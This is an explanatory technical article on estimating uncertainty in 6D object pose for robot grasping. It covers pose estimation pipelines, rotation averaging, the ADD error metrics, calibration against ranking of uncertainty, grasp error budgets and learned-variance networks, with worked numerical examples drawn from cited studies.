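# Uncertainty estimation for object pose and robot grasping in safety-critical use

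## What is a 6D pose estimate, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

Object pose estimation means working out from a camera image where an object is and which way it faces. For a rigid object, this takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so engineers call the result a 6D pose. Robots use 6D poses to pick up loose parts from a box or table. Augmented reality systems and self-driving cars use them too.

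The programs that compute these poses, called pose estimators, once relied on hand-designed geometric features. Neural networks caught up in 2020. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2020) describes that year's edition of a long-running public competition, in which five methods built wholly or partly on networks beat the geometric method that had won in 2017 and 2019.

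A network returns a pose whether or not it has a sound basis for one. According to *MaskVal* (Quentin and Goehring, 2024), a study from BMW and the Free University of Berlin, leading estimators often give either no measure of uncertainty or an overconfident one. This had not changed much by 2026, when Sarowar and Kim used FoundationPose in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*. FoundationPose, a highly accurate estimator from 2024, outputs a single pose with no estimate of its likely error. With a reliable estimate of that error, a robot could refuse a doubtful grasp, look again from another side or call a person.

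### From the image to the closed gripper

Suppose a robot has to lift a metal bracket out of a box, and its software has a 3D model of the bracket. A camera above the box takes a colour image and, on most robots, a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance.

The first stage is detection, in which a network marks the bracket's pixels with a box or an outline. Recent estimators for objects absent from the training data all start this way, and *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) found that detection is their weakest stage. The best detector of 2024 scored 52.0 out of 100 on such objects, against 79.8 for the best detector on familiar objects. If the detector outlines the wrong part, the later stages estimate that part's pose instead of the bracket's.

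A second network then matches many of the pixels inside the outline to points on the 3D model, predicting which point the camera sees at each pixel. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that match a handful of landmarks from those that match every pixel or patch. Landmark methods are quick but can lose accuracy, while the denser methods cope better with partly hidden objects. Other estimators skip the matching and predict the pose directly, or look up the most similar picture in a stored set.

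An algorithm for the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem turns the matches into a pose. Engineers measure the camera's lens geometry beforehand, so the algorithm can calculate the pixel where each model point should appear for any candidate pose. It searches for the pose that puts the model points on their matched pixels. Each match supplies two equations, one horizontal and one vertical, and a pose has six unknowns. Three matches therefore narrow the answer to a few candidates, and a fourth usually leaves only one. Some real matches are wrong, so programs often solve the problem many times from small random samples and keep the pose that fits the most matches (RANSAC).

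With a depth image, the software can also fit the model directly to the measured 3D points, which is called point cloud alignment. The classical algorithm, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each measured point with the nearest point on the model, moves the model to reduce the squared distances between the pairs, and repeats. It needs a reasonably good initial guess of the pose, because bad pairings can trap it in a wrong one.

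Many systems finish by refining the pose estimate. FoundationPose renders the object model at the estimated pose, compares the rendering with the camera image and corrects the pose. Sarowar and Kim ran five rounds of this, and each image took about 0.57 seconds on one graphics processor.

Depth data are especially useful for refinement. Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation*, trained ten copies of an estimator called SurfEmb and ran them on T-LESS, a set of images of industrial parts. From colour alone, the copies averaged 0.844 on a score for alignment in the image, but only 0.556 on a score for alignment in space. Refinement with depth raised the score in space to 0.815 and barely changed the image score, which rose to 0.848. Without depth, most of the error in space was probably along the line of sight,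 where a small change in distance barely alters the image. *6-DoF Pose Estimation of Household Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) also attributes a large share of pose error to that direction.

So far every number is relative to the camera, but controlling the arm requires the pose relative to the arm's base. If A and a are the camera's rotation and translation in the robot's coordinates, and R and t are the object's rotation and translation in the camera's coordinates, then the object has rotation AR and translation At + a in the robot's coordinates. This follows from the rule for chaining poses given in *Means of Random Variables in Lie Groups* (Khan, Ye and Chirikjian, 2025). The product At is a common source of error. If the camera is 800 mm from the part and its recorded mounting angle is wrong by one degree, the part's calculated position will be off by about 14 mm, even if its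 pose relative to the camera was estimated exactly.

Finally, the robot grasps the object. An engineer has usually stored a suitable gripper position relative to the object's model, and the same chaining rule converts that position into a target for the arm. Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?*, simulate this in four stages: the gripper starts clear of all obstacles, moves close to the object, closes, and lifts. The controller receives no sensor feedback after the initial pose estimate. The second stage, the approach, is the critical one because the pose estimate alone determines where the fingers go.

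### Rotations do not average like lengths

R and t map any point x on the object's model to its position Rx + t in the camera's coordinates. The translation t is a list of three lengths. The rotation R is a three-by-three matrix that turns the object without stretching or mirroring it. R multiplied by its transpose must give the identity matrix, and its determinant must be 1, so its nine entries depend on only three free numbers.

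Different networks or pictures often give several poses for the same object, and people want to know the centre and spread of those poses. Translations are easy to average. For example, estimates of 600 mm and 610 mm average to 605 mm.

Ordinary averaging can fail for rotations. If two estimates of a part's heading are 350° and 10°, they differ by 20° and the sensible middle is 0°, but their arithmetic mean is 180°, which points the part backwards. Averaging rotation matrices entry by entry can also fail. For example, the mean of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right about a vertical axis is a matrix that squashes the whole object onto that axis. As Khan and colleagues point out, the entry-by-entry mean of rotations is in general not a rotation.

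Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues explain in *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations* (2025) that rotations combine by multiplication and that the sum of two rotations has no physical meaning. Order also matters, because a book given a quarter turn about a vertical axis and then another about a horizontal axis ends up in a different orientation than if the turns were swapped. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the flat space of translations with the curved space of rotations.

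A workable average starts from distance. The distance between two rotations R and R′ is the angle of the single turn that takes one to the other:

angle = arccos((trace(RᵀR′) − 1) / 2)

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The mean is then the rotation with the smallest total squared distance to all the estimates. This gives 0° for the headings of 350° and 10°. It can still fail to give one answer. For the left and right quarter turns, no turn at all and a half turn are equally good means, and neither agrees with either estimate.

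### Measuring how far off a pose is

The simplest report of an error gives two figures, an angle for the rotation and a length for the translation. Degrees and millimetres do not add up, though, and the harm that a given angle does depends on the object's size. Researchers therefore usually place the 3D model in both poses and measure how far its points move. With R and t as the true pose and R′ and t′ as the estimate, ADD, the average distance, is

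ADD = average over all model points x of ‖(Rx + t) − (R′x + t′)‖

and the maximum point distance is the same expression with "maximum" in place of "average".

Suppose a pose estimate for a thin rod 200 mm long has the centre exactly right but the direction wrong by 5°. The translation error is zero, but each tip is 8.7 mm out of place. This is the maximum point distance, and the average over the rod (ADD) is half that, 4.4 mm. A common rule accepts a pose if its ADD is below a tenth of the object's diameter. The threshold for this rod is 20 mm, so the estimate passes easily. Whether the grasp works depends on where the fingers close, because the position error grows from zero at the centre to almost 9 mm at the tips.

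For robots, the maximum is arguably the better measure. Hodaň, Matas and Obdržálek argue in *On Evaluation of 6D Object Pose Estimation* that the largest surface deviation strongly indicates the chance of a successful grasp. It also depends less on how the model's points are distributed. If a tool's ornate head has thousands of points and its plain handle has a few dozen, ADD mostly measures error at the head, even when the robot must hold the handle.

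ADD counts a rotation of a symmetric object as an error even when it leaves the object unchanged, such as turning a plain cylinder about its own axis. The variant ADD-S avoids this by measuring the distance from each point to the nearest model point instead of to its own counterpart. This makes ADD-S more lenient, so its scores should not be compared directly with ADD scores. The BOP competition calculates the maximum distance under each listed symmetry of the object and uses the smallest result.

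### Two sources of uncertainty

All these measures need the true pose, which a robot does not have during operation, so it can only estimate the error. Errors come from two kinds of sources.

When a mug's handle is turned away from the camera, the visible side looks the same whether the handle points back and to the left or back and to the right. Uncertainty that comes from information missing from the input, because of noise, blur or hidden surfaces, is called aleatoric. It is irreducible for this one image, since more training would not make the handle visible, but another camera angle can remove it. Wursthorn and colleagues use a cup like this as their example of a grasp that could damage the object or the robot, and they suggest trying a different view or a different object in the bin.

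Epistemic uncertainty arises when an image contains enough information to estimate the pose but the network has not learned to use it. For example, a cast part may be in clear view under good light, but the network's training images included nothing like it. Training on images of the part would help, but a better camera would not. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) traces this uncertainty to gaps in the training data, the design of the network and chance events in training, such as the random starting values.

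Older pose estimators work only on the objects they were trained on. In the 2024 BOP competition, methods had at most five minutes to prepare for a new object, using its 3D model but no photographs of it. A new shape alone is therefore a weaker warning sign than it used to be. Unfamiliar materials and lighting remain a concern because, as Quentin and Goehring note, many estimators are trained only on computer-generated images and then used on real ones.

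The two sources can overlap. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, argue that a very noisy image of a familiar object should raise both kinds of uncertainty, since the noise makes the input less like the training data. The distinction still matters in practice, because a figure that reflects only aleatoric uncertainty can be small for the cast part, where the network is most likely to be wrong.

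### Calibration, ranking and sharpness

An estimator might report, with each pose, a predicted standard deviation for its error in millimetres. Calibration, ranking and sharpness are three separate properties of these predictions. They are calibrated if, over many poses, the errors are as large as the predicted standard deviations imply. They rank well if sorting poses by predicted standard deviation puts good poses ahead of bad ones. They are sharper when the predicted standard deviations are smaller.

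Two invented estimators show how these can differ. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider errors along one direction only and assume they follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

Estimator A reports a standard deviation of 5 mm for every pose, and its errors do have that standard deviation, so it is calibrated. But some of its poses are off by 1 mm and others by 12 mm, and the reported figure doesn't distinguish them. If the gripper tolerates errors of up to 5 mm, each grasp has a 68% chance of being within tolerance. Based on this figure, the robot can only accept every pose or refuse every pose.

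Estimator B reports an error standard deviation of 1 mm on easy views and 4 mm on hard ones, when the true values are 2 mm and 8 mm. It ranks the views correctly but is overconfident by a factor of two. The pose error is within the same gripper's tolerance on 98.8% of the easy views and 47% of the hard ones, so if the robot declines the hard views, the grasps it does attempt are much more likely to be within tolerance.

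B is also much easier to repair. Comparing its reported uncertainties with measured errors shows that they are too small by a factor of two, and doubling them all makes B calibrated without changing how it ranks its estimates. Rescaling doesn't help A, because A would still report the same uncertainty for every estimate. Repairing B this way assumes that the factor of two found in testing also holds on the factory floor.

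Researchers measure these properties in a few standard ways. Coverage is the share of cases in which the stated range contains the true value, so 90% ranges should contain it in 90% of cases. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the estimator gave to the true value, and lower is better. It penalises both errors that are large relative to the stated spread and spreads that are wider than necessary. Rank correlation compares the ranking of cases by stated uncertainty with their ranking by actual error, and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

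With equal numbers of easy and hard views for B, the two estimators compare as follows.

| | Reported spread | True spread | Coverage of 90% ranges | Negative log-likelihood | Rank correlation with actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 mm | 5 mm | 90% | 3.03 | undefined (constant report) |
| B | 1 mm or 4 mm | 2 mm or 8 mm | 59% | 3.61 | about 0.60 |
| B with reports doubled | 2 mm or 8 mm | 2 mm or 8 mm | 90% | 2.81 | about 0.60 |

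A scores better than B on negative log-likelihood, although A is useless for choosing between poses. Doubling the uncertainties B reports reverses the order. A single score such as this mixes calibration with the other properties, so one cannot tell from a poor value which of them caused it.

Sharpness is useful only when coverage is right. B's original ranges are the narrowest in the table, but they miss the truth in 41% of cases instead of 10%. A range as wide as the whole box always contains the part, but it is useless. Average width can also be misleading. A and the corrected B both average 5 mm, but B is more useful because of how its width varies from view to view.

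B sorts its views without a mistake, yet its rank correlation looks low because individual errors depend partly on chance. A hard view sometimes yields a small error and an easy view a larger one, so even perfect knowledge of the risk cannot predict the order of individual errors. For the same reason, a published correlation of 0.6 may be close to the best that anyone could reach.

Real estimators show the same split between calibration and ranking. FoundationPose does not output an uncertainty, so Sarowar and Kim estimated one by collecting its errors on training images with known poses and resampling them for new images. They tested several ways of choosing the errors on 2,579 images. When they used errors from similar images of the same object, 90% ranges for position contained the true value in 84% of cases, and the rank correlation between stated spread and actual error was 0.65. When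 they chose from the object's past errors at random, coverage was 85% and the correlation was only 0.38. The two versions have nearly the same coverage, but only the first gives much indication of which positions to distrust.

Many evaluations nonetheless focus on calibration. *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) evaluates its uncertainties by coverage, separately for each component of the pose. Wursthorn and colleagues propose a calibration score on which 1 is perfect. They tested it on 10,000 simulated predictions whose errors had a constant standard deviation. Reporting that standard deviation for every prediction scored 0.990, so an estimator like A would get a nearly perfect score.

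A calibration score for orientation also depends on how the rotations are written, so it means little without that information. Wursthorn and colleagues scored their SurfEmb ensemble's orientation calibration on T-LESS at 90.5% with each rotation written as an axis and an angle, but at 76.7% with rotations written as quaternions, which use four linked numbers. They suspect that a separate normal distribution for each of the four numbers describes the errors poorly.

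### Why one confident error matters more to a robot arm

When an image search returns one wrong picture among twenty, the user can spot the mistake at a glance, and it has no physical effect. A robot arm that works as in the simulations of Joyce and colleagues acts on the pose estimate it receives, applying force without checking the estimate again. Quentin and Goehring report that errors in industry lead to failed grasps, collisions with the part or its surroundings, damage and downtime. A person within the arm's reach could also be injured.

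An average score can miss rare errors. In a simulation by Wursthorn and colleagues, the calibration score barely changed when the stated uncertainty was wrong in 0.01% of cases. They consider this robustness a strength, and it is useful for comparing methods, but for a robot arm those few cases may be the ones that end in a collision.

Overconfidence also matters most in the rare cases. On an easy view, estimator B reports a spread of 1 mm, which implies that the error exceeds the gripper's 5 mm tolerance about once in 1.7 million picks. The true spread is 2 mm, so the true rate is about one in 80. At 2,000 easy picks a day, the reported spread implies one such miss in a little over two years, but the true spread would produce about 25 a day.

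## When does an error in the pose make a grasp fail?

A grasp fails when the fingers close too far from their intended position on the object. Pose error is one of several causes. The tolerable distance depends on the gripper, the object's shape and what the robot must do with the object next.

### Adding up the errors

Engineers add up the causes of error in an error budget. An orientation error of angle θ moves a point by up to 2r sin(θ/2), where the lever arm r is the point's distance from the object's centre. A 5° error therefore moves a point 100 mm from the centre, such as a tip of the rod in the earlier example, by up to about 8.7 mm.

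The second item is hand-eye calibration, the measurement of the camera's position and angle relative to the arm. The lever arm for an error in the camera's angle is the distance between the camera and the object. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a robot for biology experiments, derives an error bound with two parts. One is constant and comes from the camera's position error, and the other comes from its angle error and grows in proportion to this distance.

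According to *cuRoboV2* (2026), standard calibration with a printed checkerboard can reach millimetre-level accuracy. *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) reports mean errors of 1.29 mm and 0.39° for a method that scans the robot's own base. At a distance of 800 mm, the 0.39° error shifts the object's estimated position by 5.4 mm, about four times the position error.

The arm adds its own error. Industrial arms often return to within 0.1 mm of a taught position. But a vision-guided arm moves to positions that nobody taught it, so small errors in the assumed lengths of its links also shift the gripper away from its target.

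Suppose the robot grips the metal bracket from the earlier example 100 mm from its centre, with the camera 800 mm away. The calibration errors below are the means just given, and the other sizes are assumptions.

| Source | Size of error | Shift at the fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated position | 3 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Estimated orientation | 5° | 8.7 mm |
| Camera position | 1.29 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Camera angle | 0.39° | 5.4 mm |
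| Arm | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |

If all five shifts point the same way, they add up to 18.9 mm. Independent errors seldom line up like this, so a more typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 11 mm. A gripper that opens to 85 mm around a bracket 55 mm wide has 15 mm of clearance on each side, which is enough for an 11 mm error, but an error of 18.9 mm would make a finger hit the bracket.

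Calibration error should be treated separately because it hardly changes between picks from the same spot. In this example, it can reduce the clearance on one side by 6.7 mm on every pick, leaving 8.3 mm. A 5° orientation error in the same direction is then enough to cause a collision. The pose estimator's stated uncertainty does not include calibration error, because it covers only the pose relative to the camera.

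*Eye-in-Finger* (2025) describes a robot that picked and placed LEGO bricks after the experimenters deliberately added errors to its calibration, with 12 attempts at each size of error. Without visual feedback, the success rate dropped sharply once the error passed 0.8 mm. With a camera in the finger to correct the motion, it stayed at 100% up to 2.0 mm.

In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) simulated nine grippers on 21 household objects with perfectly known poses. Grippers with narrow jaws often failed by colliding with the object, while wider ones, which have more clearance, were more prone to let it slip.

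### Why a single colour camera misjudges distance

A colour image shows an object's distance mainly through its apparent size, which changes slowly with distance. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, an object 100 mm wide at a distance of 800 mm appears 600 × 100 / 800 = 75 pixels wide. Moving the object 10 mm sideways shifts its image by 7.5 pixels, which is easy to detect, but moving it 10 mm further away narrows the image by only 0.9 pixels, less than half a pixel at each edge.

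A one-pixel error in the object's position in the image shifts its estimated position sideways by 1.3 mm, but a one-pixel error in its width in the image changes its estimated distance by about 10.7 mm. The ratio of the two errors is the object's distance divided by its actual width, here eight, so the distance error is worst for small objects seen from far away.

The harm a distance error does depends on the direction of the grasp. When the camera looks straight down and the gripper descends from above, the error lies along the gripper's path. Goodrich, Kuefler and Richards (2020) explain in *Depth by Poking* that if the estimated distance is too short, the gripper stops early and has to descend slowly until it touches the object, and if the estimate is too long, the gripper may hit the object hard.

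A depth camera removes much of this error on ordinary surfaces, but not on shiny or transparent ones. Goodrich and colleagues compared a depth camera's readings with the height at which a suction tool actually touched the object. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 22 mm for ordinary consumer goods, partly because the suction cup compressed, and 428 mm for shiny or transparent items. A network trained on the touch data reduced these errors to about 13 mm and 20 mm.

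### Simulated grasps from real images

In *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined real photographs with simulated grasps to find out how often real pose errors make a grasp fail. They ran three estimators that use only colour images (EPOS, GDRNPP and ZebraPose) on 15 objects. Seven were household goods from the YCB-V dataset, chosen because they are among its easiest. The other eight were small toys, tools and containers from LM-O, a dataset where objects partly hide one another.

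For each object and gripper, the researchers designed one sensible grasp by hand. The simulator placed the object alone in a standard pose and shifted the planned grasp by exactly the error the estimator had made on the photograph. The gripper then closed and lifted without feedback. A grasp counted as a success if the object's centre had moved no more than 5 cm relative to the gripper after 15 seconds.

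The tests used a parallel gripper, which has two flat fingers, and an underactuated hand, which has fewer motors than joints, so its fingers wrap around whatever they touch. The hand made 3,152 attempts for each estimator. The parallel gripper made 3,010 because it could not fit around the egg carton.

Success ranged from 3.8%, for a toy ape with EPOS and the parallel gripper, to 100% for several boxes. The averages were as follows.

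| Dataset | Estimator | Mean rotation error | Mean translation error | Success, parallel gripper | Success, underactuated hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCB-V | EPOS | 10.1° | 40.7 mm | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| YCB-V | GDRNPP | 6.3° | 13.3 mm | 72.8% | 92.6% |
| YCB-V | ZebraPose | 7.1° | 24.6 mm | 67.2% | 91.9% |
| LM-O | EPOS | 23.4° | 135.2 mm | 30.5% | 41.9% |
| LM-O | GDRNPP | 11.1° | 56.1 mm | 40.4% | 57.1% |
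| LM-O | ZebraPose | 9.2° | 120.5 mm | 58.4% | 73.9% |

On YCB-V, grasps succeed more often with the estimators that have smaller errors. On LM-O, however, grasps succeed much more often with ZebraPose than with GDRNPP for both grippers, even though ZebraPose's mean translation error is more than twice as large.

### What an average error hides

A few very large errors can dominate the mean error, but each causes only one grasp to fail. Suppose one estimator is wrong by 8 mm nine times and by 1,100 mm once, while another is wrong by 56 mm all ten times. Their mean errors are 117 mm and 56 mm. If the gripper tolerates errors of up to 20 mm, the first estimator succeeds nine times and the second fails every time.

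Something similar probably happened on LM-O. In the companion study with the four-stage simulation described earlier, Joyce and colleagues report medians for the same estimators, excluding images in which more than half of the object was hidden. ZebraPose has a lower median translation error than GDRNPP on all eight LM-O objects, for example 7.3 mm against 19.0 mm on the toy duck. Its largest errors are also smaller on seven of the eight. On the eighth, the egg carton, a tenth of ZebraPose's errors exceed a metre, which alone adds over 100 mm to its mean error for that object. The parallel gripper was never tried on the carton.

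The median error is also an incomplete guide to grasp success. ZebraPose's median translation errors for a cracker box and a bleach bottle are nearly equal, at 8.8 mm and 8.3 mm, but the parallel gripper lifted the box in 86% of trials and the bottle in only 20%. Larger occasional errors on the bottle explain some of this gap, but they cannot account for failures in four trials out of five. Joyce and colleagues conclude that the gripper is the limiting factor when pose errors are small and success is still low. The underactuated hand, given the same pose estimates, lifted the bottle in 76% of trials. The simulated bottles are also perfectly stiff, and a real one might deform enough for a slightly crooked grasp to hold.

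In separate simulation studies, Joyce and colleagues and Burde and colleagues found that translation error predicts failure much better than rotation error. Burde and colleagues ran 18.9 million simulations to test whether grasps that work with the exact pose still work with an estimated one. With poses from FoundationPose, 89.9% still worked, compared with 59.4% for MegaPose, an older estimator. Small errors had little effect, but success fell steeply beyond a threshold. The objects in these simulations float, so the results leave out failures in which the fingers would hit a table.

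For small objects and good estimators, translation error usually matters more than rotation error, because a 3° rotation error moves a point 50 mm from the centre by only 2.6 mm. Rotation error can matter more for some shapes. When Joyce and colleagues tested the parallel gripper on a mustard bottle using GDRNPP's poses, rotation error was a better predictor of grasp failure than translation error, because the grasp fails when the fingers do not line up with the bottle's narrow side.

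### Tolerance depends on the task

Many robots must also place the part, which can require far more precision than lifting it. In *Benchmarking pose estimation for robot manipulation*, Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2021) measured the error tolerance of four tasks on a real arm. They moved the gripper away from the correct grasp in small steps until every attempt failed. They then made over 3,400 attempts per task with random errors inside those limits. The robot could make about 1,100 attempts a day.

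In the first task, the arm had to pick up a motor cap and install it on an engine. It always failed if the grasp was off by more than 9 mm along one axis or 1 mm along another. The limits for rotation were 6.3° about one axis and 0.5° about the other two. For a simpler task, picking up a faceplate and dropping it, the limits were 15° about every axis and up to 21 mm of translation, depending on the direction.

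A single distance such as ADD cannot express limits like these. A 5 mm error is harmless along the motor cap's first axis but makes the grasp fail along the second, yet ADD is 5 mm in both cases. Hietanen and colleagues found that ranking six pose estimation methods by ADD gave a similar order to ranking them by their chance of success, but the ADD scores did not indicate how often the robot would succeed. The best methods' success rates were only 64% on the faceplate and between 24% and 28% on the three engine tasks. All six are older geometric methods, so these rates are weak evidence of how current estimators would perform, but the tolerances still apply because they depend on the parts and the gripper.

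Better estimators have since made grasping easy in some settings, but not assembly. *Learning Where it Matters* (Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested FoundationPose with a depth camera about 10 cm from a plastic fan cover. All 50 estimates fell within ±1 mm and ±3.3°. Across four tasks, a robot that relied only on pose estimates and planned motions picked up and roughly placed the parts in 97% of trials, but completed the task in 55%. It stocked a shelf in 98% of trials and fitted the fan cover in 22%. Switching to a trained controller for the last stage, which also used force measurements, raised the average completion rate to 96%.

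### Predicting failure before the grasp

If a robot knows both how wrong its pose might be and which errors the task tolerates, it can calculate its chance of success. Naik, Iversen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty*, do this in two steps. Beforehand, they shift and turn the object's pose in a simulator by many different amounts, attempt the grasp each time and store which errors it survives. During operation, the robot assigns a probability to each possible error in its current estimate and adds up the probabilities of the survivable ones:

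chance of success = sum over all errors e of a(e) × p(e)

where p(e) is the probability of error e, and a(e) is 1 if the simulated grasp survived that error and 0 if it did not.

The chance that a grasp will succeed is a better measure than pose uncertainty alone, because it can be high even when the pose errors are large. For example, a bowl's rotation about its vertical axis may be completely unknown, but a grasp on the rim from above works at any such angle.

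Naik and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with five household objects and 20 trials per object. In 16 of those 20 trials, something hid about 30% or 50% of the object from the first camera position. The robot attempted the grasp if the calculated chance of success exceeded 0.6, and otherwise moved to the next of eight camera positions. The researchers compared the method with three alternatives.

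| Rule for attempting the grasp | Successes | Failures | No attempt | Average views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, from the first view | 58 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimator's own confidence is high | 72 | 28 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Possible poses form a single cluster | 75 | 16 | 9 | 3.69 |
| Calculated chance exceeds 0.6 | 91 | 6 | 3 | 2.92 |

Extra views explain only part of the gain over the first rule, because the single-cluster rule used more views and did worse. Under that rule, the robot did not attempt to grasp the bowl in 7 of 20 trials, although the bowl's rotation about its axis did not matter for the grasp. With the new method, the robot attempted all 20 grasps and succeeded in 17.

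The calculated chance is not a calibrated probability. It seldom rose above 70% for the bowl and the mug, even when they were in plain view, so the researchers set the threshold with these objects in mind. The robot succeeded in 94% of the grasps it attempted, but the grip was unstable in 19 of the 91 successes. The simulated gripper differed slightly from the real one.

Joyce and colleagues predict grasp success without a pose distribution or a stored map of tolerable errors. Their three estimators each estimate the object's pose from the same image, and the pose from one of them, the principal, guides the grasp. They subtract the principal's pose from each of the other two poses, which gives three signed differences in position and three in angle each time. A small network takes these 12 numbers and outputs a predicted chance of success. It has four hidden layers, of 16, 8, 4 and 4 units,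 and learns from the outcomes of the simulated grasps.

ADD discards the sign and direction of a disagreement. It is the same whether two estimators disagree by 20 mm along the line of sight or across the fingers, but the consequences for the grasp may differ. For comparison, the researchers adapted an earlier method that measures disagreement by ADD. It predicts success when the average ADD between the principal estimator and the other two is below a threshold set separately for each object.

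The table gives the share of grasps whose outcome each method predicted correctly, averaged over the three choices of principal. The first row, derived from the published success rates, is the score for ignoring the image and always predicting the more common outcome for each object.

| Prediction | Parallel gripper | Underactuated hand |
|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome for the object | about 75% | about 80% |
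| Threshold on ADD | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Separate network for each object | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| One network for all objects | 88.8% | 91.3% |

The threshold on ADD is only four to six percentage points better than ignoring the image, while the network trained on all objects is 11 to 13 points better. That network also beats the networks trained on one object each, so what it learns from one object's failures helps with others. Training it on both grippers as well lowered the scores slightly, to 87.6% and 90.4%.

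Several features of the test probably make the network look better than it is. Joyce and colleagues saved the network at many stages of training and reported the version that scored best on the test images, whereas they set the ADD thresholds on training images alone. They also split the images into training and test sets at random, and because LM-O shows a single scene, both sets contain the same arrangement of objects. All the grasps were simulated, with estimated weights and friction and no other objects in the way. Finally, accuracy counts refusing a good grasp and attempting a bad one as equal mistakes, although only the second can damage the part.

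Joyce and colleagues considered generating more training data by shifting poses at random in the simulator, as Naik and colleagues do, but decided against it because errors in real estimates are linked. An error in translation often compensates for one in rotation, and random shifts do not reproduce that relationship. This is a good reason not to train a predictor on random shifts, but a weaker objection to the map of Naik and colleagues, which only records whether the grasp succeeds despite each error. The pose distribution gives the probability of each error, so the result depends on how accurate that distribution is.

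### When the object moves

In *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (July 2026), Hagelskjær used a real robot arm with a 3D sensor and a two-finger gripper to take small industrial parts from a bin and insert them in a set orientation. Grasps failed because the gripper moved other objects on its way in, and they pushed the intended part out of place. He reports that pose errors did not significantly affect whether the robot grasped these parts.

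This does not contradict the simulations. Hagelskjær's robot had depth data and roughly cylindrical parts, which a parallel gripper can hold at any rotation about their long axis. Joyce and colleagues used only colour images, and some of their objects were poorly suited to the gripper. Both simulation studies also placed one object at a time, so no other object could disturb it. Hagelskjær does not report the number of failures by cause, and three parts in one robot cell are a narrow basis for a general rule.

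His result still means that the error budget must include any movement of the part after the camera takes the picture, which no pose estimator can measure. In a full bin, the part may move before the fingers close, so even a successful grasp may hold it at the wrong angle. Without further checks, 89% of insertions succeeded. When the robot first moved each part to an empty tray, estimated its pose again and picked it up from there, all 40 insertions succeeded.

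## How does a neural network estimate its own pose error?

To calculate the chance that a grasp will succeed, a robot needs an estimate of how wrong the pose might be. The most convenient source is the network that estimated the pose, and many networks already output a confidence score. In a common design, the network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a landmark on the object. The brightest pixel marks the keypoint's most likely location, and its value serves as the confidence score.

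These scores are a weak warning on their own. Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, tested them on LM-O, the dataset of partly hidden objects, using the lowest keypoint score in each pose as the warning. When one pose had a rotation error above 5° and another had a smaller error, the worse pose had the lower score in 66% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 80% when Chan fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to all the keypoint scores together. Fitting the model used a fifth of the test images and their true poses, so a factory would first have to photograph its own parts and measure their poses.

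A raw score has no unit, but an error budget needs millimetres and degrees. Researchers use four main methods to estimate error in these units. They train the network to predict its own error, run it repeatedly with random parts switched off, train several copies, or train it to output how much evidence supports its prediction.

### Learned variance

In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed giving a network an extra output s, the predicted standard deviation of its error. If y is the true value and m is the network's estimate, training minimises

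loss = (y − m)² / (2s²) + ½ log s²

This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from a constant. The first term is large when the error is large compared with s. The second term grows with s, so the network cannot minimize the loss by always predicting a huge error.

Suppose that the network cannot distinguish hard images from easy ones in a set of a thousand training images, so it predicts the same error s for all of them, and that its mean squared error on them is 25 mm². The average loss is 12.5 with s = 1 mm, 2.1 with s = 5 mm, and 3.0 with s = 20 mm, so understating the error raises the loss much more than overstating it. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = 25 mm², which means the loss is lowest when s equals the actual root-mean-square error, 5 mm.

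In *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation*, Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener applied this loss to drones that inspect power lines. They first trained PoET, a network that predicts poses directly from a colour image, on 100,000 synthetic images. Then they froze it, so its poses could no longer change, and trained two small extra networks to predict the variances of position and rotation. Training the extra networks took 10 passes through the data, compared with 50 for PoET. On a small onboard computer, they raised the processing time from 106.7 to 107.4 milliseconds per image.

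To test the variances, the researchers simulated a flight around a power pole and calculated 95% intervals for the six pose components of each of three insulators. In their table, 17 of the 18 intervals covered the true value in 95% to 100% of cases, and the interval for the distance to one insulator covered it in 84%. The researchers nevertheless report coverage above 90% for every interval.

A 95% interval that covers only 90% of cases misses twice as often as it should, and one that covers 84% misses about three times as often. For a robot arm, an error in any of the six pose components can also spoil a grasp. Even if each interval covers exactly 95% of cases and the misses are independent, all six contain the true value only 74% of the time.

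Coverage near 100% is also a drawback, because it means the intervals are wider than necessary. The formula printed in the paper sets them at ±0.82 standard deviations, although a 95% interval needs ±1.96. If the researchers used that formula, correct standard deviations would have given only 59% coverage, so the predicted ones must be far too large.

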